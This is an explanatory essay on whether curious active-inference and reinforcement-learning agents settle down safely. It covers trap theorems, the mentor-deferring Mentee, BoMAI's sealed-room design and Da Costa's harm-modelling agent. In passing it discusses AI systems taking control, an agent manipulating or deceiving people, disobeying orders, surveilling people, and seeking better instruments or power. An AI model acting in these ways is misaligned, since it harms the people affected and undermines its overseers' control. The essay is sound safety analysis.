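An agent whose preferences are satisfied may still keep acting, even when its curiosity has almost faded, because a tiny information gain can tip the choice between plans it prefers equally. Keeping a preference satisfied can also take endless work. Suppose the preferred state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, and failure is 13.8 nats worse than success. Cutting that chance to 1 in 10,000 is worth 0.012 nats per step. An agent with nothing more urgent to do might build defences for this small improvement.

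Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which considers AI systems in general, recommends granting wishes that take few resources to grant, such as a high score from a grader. But the essay calls this "not an indefinitely scalable solution", because systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

Preferences may not stay fixed either. Da Costa and colleagues allow an agent to learn its preferences from experience, so the state it would settle into can change.

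Lasting information gain mainly undermines the claim that curiosity fades, but some of its sources also make preferences harder to satisfy.

| Source of the gain | Problem for the argument | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Many fixed unknowns | Curiosity fades, but perhaps not within the agent's working life | Preferences can end exploration much earlier |
| A growing model | New parts renew curiosity, and a new state may have no preference attached to it | Growth slows in a simple, stable world |
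| Drift | Curiosity persists, and the agent has to keep working to stay in its preferred state | The agent may be able to track the drift without going anywhere |
| Endless facts | Curiosity persists if the agent can choose what to look up | Most of the facts do not help it get what it prefers |
| A small memory | The agent keeps relearning what it has forgotten | It could value only information that it can retain and use |

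### How far the replies go

One general defence is that an agent's curiosity stays subordinate to its preferences. De Vries argues that the pressure to learn in an active inference agent is not general curiosity but "is shaped by the agent's preferred outcomes". This describes the agent's overall choices better than its information terms, which can value a useless fact as highly as a useful one. Preferences restrain curiosity only when exploring conflicts with them, and looking at an irrelevant ball did not conflict with the three-ball agent's preferences.

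Lasting curiosity may also be compatible with staying in one place, as it is for the agent beside its thermometer. But that agent could still gain more from better equipment. If a new thermometer cut the error variance from 1 to 0.01, the gain would rise from 0.05 to 0.48 nats per step, which adds about 430 nats over 1,000 steps. If the temperature never changed, the new thermometer would add at most 2.3 nats in total, however long the agent used it. A persistent gain can therefore give an agent a lasting reason to acquire better instruments, or more of them, even if it never explores in the ordinary sense.

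Designers can also penalize harmful outcomes heavily enough to outweigh any information the agent is likely to gain. This works only if the agent foresees the harm, but exploration takes it where its predictions are poorest. Suppose an agent believes a corridor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding a trap with a penalty of 8 nats. It calculates an expected penalty of 0.008 nats, so it enters to gain 0.05 nats of information. If the real chance is 1 in 10, the expected penalty is 0.8 nats and the agent should have stayed out.

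### Exploration in a world with traps

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption in their 2020 paper. They study strongly asymptotically optimal agents, such as Inq, whose expected reward in any computable environment approaches the best that any agent could achieve from the same position. An agent in a trap it can't escape can still meet this standard, because no agent could do better from there.

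Their main theorem is that if no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. They call an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before this was true of it. The proof runs roughly as follows.

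1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a limited number of times, although the situation that allows it keeps recurring.
2. There is a computable environment that matches the true one so far but would give maximal reward for ever after one more try.
3. The agent has to do well in that environment too, and cannot rule it out without trying again. The same reasoning applies after every further try, so the agent tries everything infinitely often.
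4. If one of these courses of action has a chance of at least *ε* of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which tends to zero.

With *ε* at 1%, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

The assumption about reward matters because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum has little more to gain. A separate condition, concerning traps, is that destruction stays accessible. This requires the agent to keep meeting a recognisable situation in which some course of action would destroy it with at least a fixed probability.

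Inq's total information gain is finite and its exploration becomes rare, yet the theorem still applies to it, so fading curiosity is not enough to make an agent safe in the long run. But the theorem gives no time frame, and over any limited period the risk depends heavily on how often the agent explores. Suppose each exploratory trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing permanent harm. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* makes about 14 trips in a million steps and has a 0.14% chance of causing such harm. An agent that explores every 26 steps, as often as our earlier agent checked a drifting temperature, makes about 38,000 trips and has a 98% chance.

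An active inference agent with a fixed curiosity weight is not necessarily asymptotically optimal, so the theorem may not cover it. It can permanently stop trying an option, as the reward-seeking agent did in Cohen and colleagues' two-action example. They consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth it.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, who could be a person. Mentee estimates how much it would learn about its environment and about how the mentor acts if the mentor took over for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward.

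With a suitable discount on future rewards, the probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor tends to zero, and Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would get from the same position. The mentor does not have to be an expert or even recognise every danger, because a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions that is too complicated and unfamiliar to occur to them.

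The researchers tested an approximate version of Mentee in 20 simulated runs on a 10-by-10 grid, where traps gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp or Thompson sampling. The agents that explored by themselves kept exploring until they fell into traps. The design makes only exploration safe, so Mentee could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

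#### The limited-exploration theorem

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, use a mentor in a different design. Their agent, BoMAI, works in separate episodes on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions. The probability of this in episode *i*, written *p_i*, is *η* times the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1. By the same reasoning that limits Inq's exploration,

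$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i^2\right] \le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\text{mentor})\,w(\text{world})}$$

where *w*(mentor) and *w*(world) are the prior probabilities of the mentor's true way of acting and of the true environment.

Suppose BoMAI starts with 100 possible mentors and 1,000 possible worlds, all equally likely, and *η* is 0.1. The entropy over the combinations is ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats. Averaged over all the combinations, the expected number of episodes in which the mentor has at least a 10% chance of taking over is at most 115. For any particular combination, the theorem guarantees only that this number is below about 11.5 million.

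The limits on how often Mentee and BoMAI explore both require a prior with finite entropy that gives the truth a positive probability. Without finite entropy, the proofs, like the one for Inq, give no such limit. An agent that keeps inventing hypotheses and giving each a substantial probability would therefore have no proven limit on how often it explores. If it explores through a mentor, the main drawback is that a person has to stay available, but if it explores by itself, dangerous exploration may never become rare.

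The designers could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, but they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

BoMAI's safety does not depend on its curiosity fading. It seeks reward only within the current episode and cannot affect the outside world until the episode is over, so power over that world would not help it get reward. The researchers argue that BoMAI will eventually learn this, given an assumption about its world model that they tested empirically.

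### Agents that model people's preferences

Da Costa and colleagues also seek safety in an agent's preferences. They propose that agents learn a model of the world that includes people's own models. In active inference, those models contain the people's preferences. They define a person's well-being as the log probability of the person's experiences under their own model, and harm as the negative of well-being, so both are measured in nats.

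As an illustration, they sketch Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. Their agent minimises

$$G = \text{risk about the person's harm} + \text{ambiguity about the person's harm}$$

The agent prefers outcomes in which harm to the person is low, and acts to reduce its uncertainty about that harm. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that the agent could learn Asimov's other two laws, which concern obeying orders and protecting its own existence, as means to this end.

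They present this as a conceptual sketch, since nobody has yet built agents that can represent other agents with different models in the way it requires. They warn that an agent could use its understanding of people to manipulate or deceive them, and that it might disobey an order if it judged that disobeying would be better for the person. They suggest limiting its power to intervene until it understands people well enough.

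This design would probably produce lasting curiosity. People change, so the agent's knowledge of their well-being goes out of date and it keeps having reason to learn more. If a person's well-being drifted like the room temperature and checks on it were equally noisy, each check would offer about 0.05 nats for as long as the agent ran. The agent could get this information by asking politely or by constant surveillance, and the drive to reduce ambiguity gives the agent no reason to prefer asking. To prefer it, the agent would have to infer that the person dislikes surveillance and count surveillance as harm.

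### Making curiosity end

Designers who want an agent to settle into stable behavior can try to end its curiosity directly. None of the following methods ends all information-seeking, and each has a drawback in a changing world, where an agent's knowledge becomes outdated if it stops learning.

| Method | Information the agent may still seek | Cost in a changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the structure | About states and parameters | The agent has to fit new things into old categories |
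| Inflate the counts | About states | The agent is slow to notice that a probability has changed |
| Lower the curiosity weight | Whatever helps it satisfy its preferences | The agent misses changes in places it no longer visits |
| Restrict the targets | About the chosen targets | The agent knows little about anything else if its needs change |

Freezing the structure is hardest to justify for a physical agent. De Vries gives the example of an agent in traffic, which may have to track from 2 to 20 other road users as they come and go. It may also lose one of its own sensors. Da Costa and colleagues note that the causal structure of a world can change, as it does between the levels of some video games.

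An agent that inflates its counts loses its curiosity without learning anything. Suppose an agent has seen 80 heads in 100 flips when someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 20% of the time. If it keeps counting as usual, it needs about 100 more flips before its estimated chance of heads falls to 50%. If it first multiplies its counts by 512, as in the three-ball task, it needs about 51,200. During that time, its expected information gain is only about 0.00001 nats per flip.

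An agent with a low curiosity weight can still revise its beliefs but may not collect the observations it needs to do so. If it stops checking the drifting room temperature for 1,000 steps, the temperature will typically have moved by about three times the thermometer's error. An agent that plans ahead may still check it when a wrong guess would have bad consequences, so even a weight of zero does not end all exploration. Li and colleagues warn that short-sighted exploitation can waste resources, as excessive curiosity does. They advise users to test whether an agent's goals and confidence fit the task, and not to treat theoretical guarantees as "blanket safety assurances".

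A simulation in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) suggests that restricting the targets of an agent's curiosity could leave gaps in what it learns. The simulated agents have several bodily needs. If an agent concentrates on a single need, its body passes through fewer different conditions, and it learns little about the levels it rarely reaches. The experiment changes which need the agent prioritises, not which information it values, so it doesn't test restricted curiosity directly.

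Restricting the targets still gives designers the most precise control. If the three-ball agent valued information only about the 81 rules, it could expect to gain at most 4.39 nats in total from its curiosity. It could still look at the balls it needed to see to answer correctly, if it planned far enough ahead. But the designers have to know in advance what the agent will need to find out.
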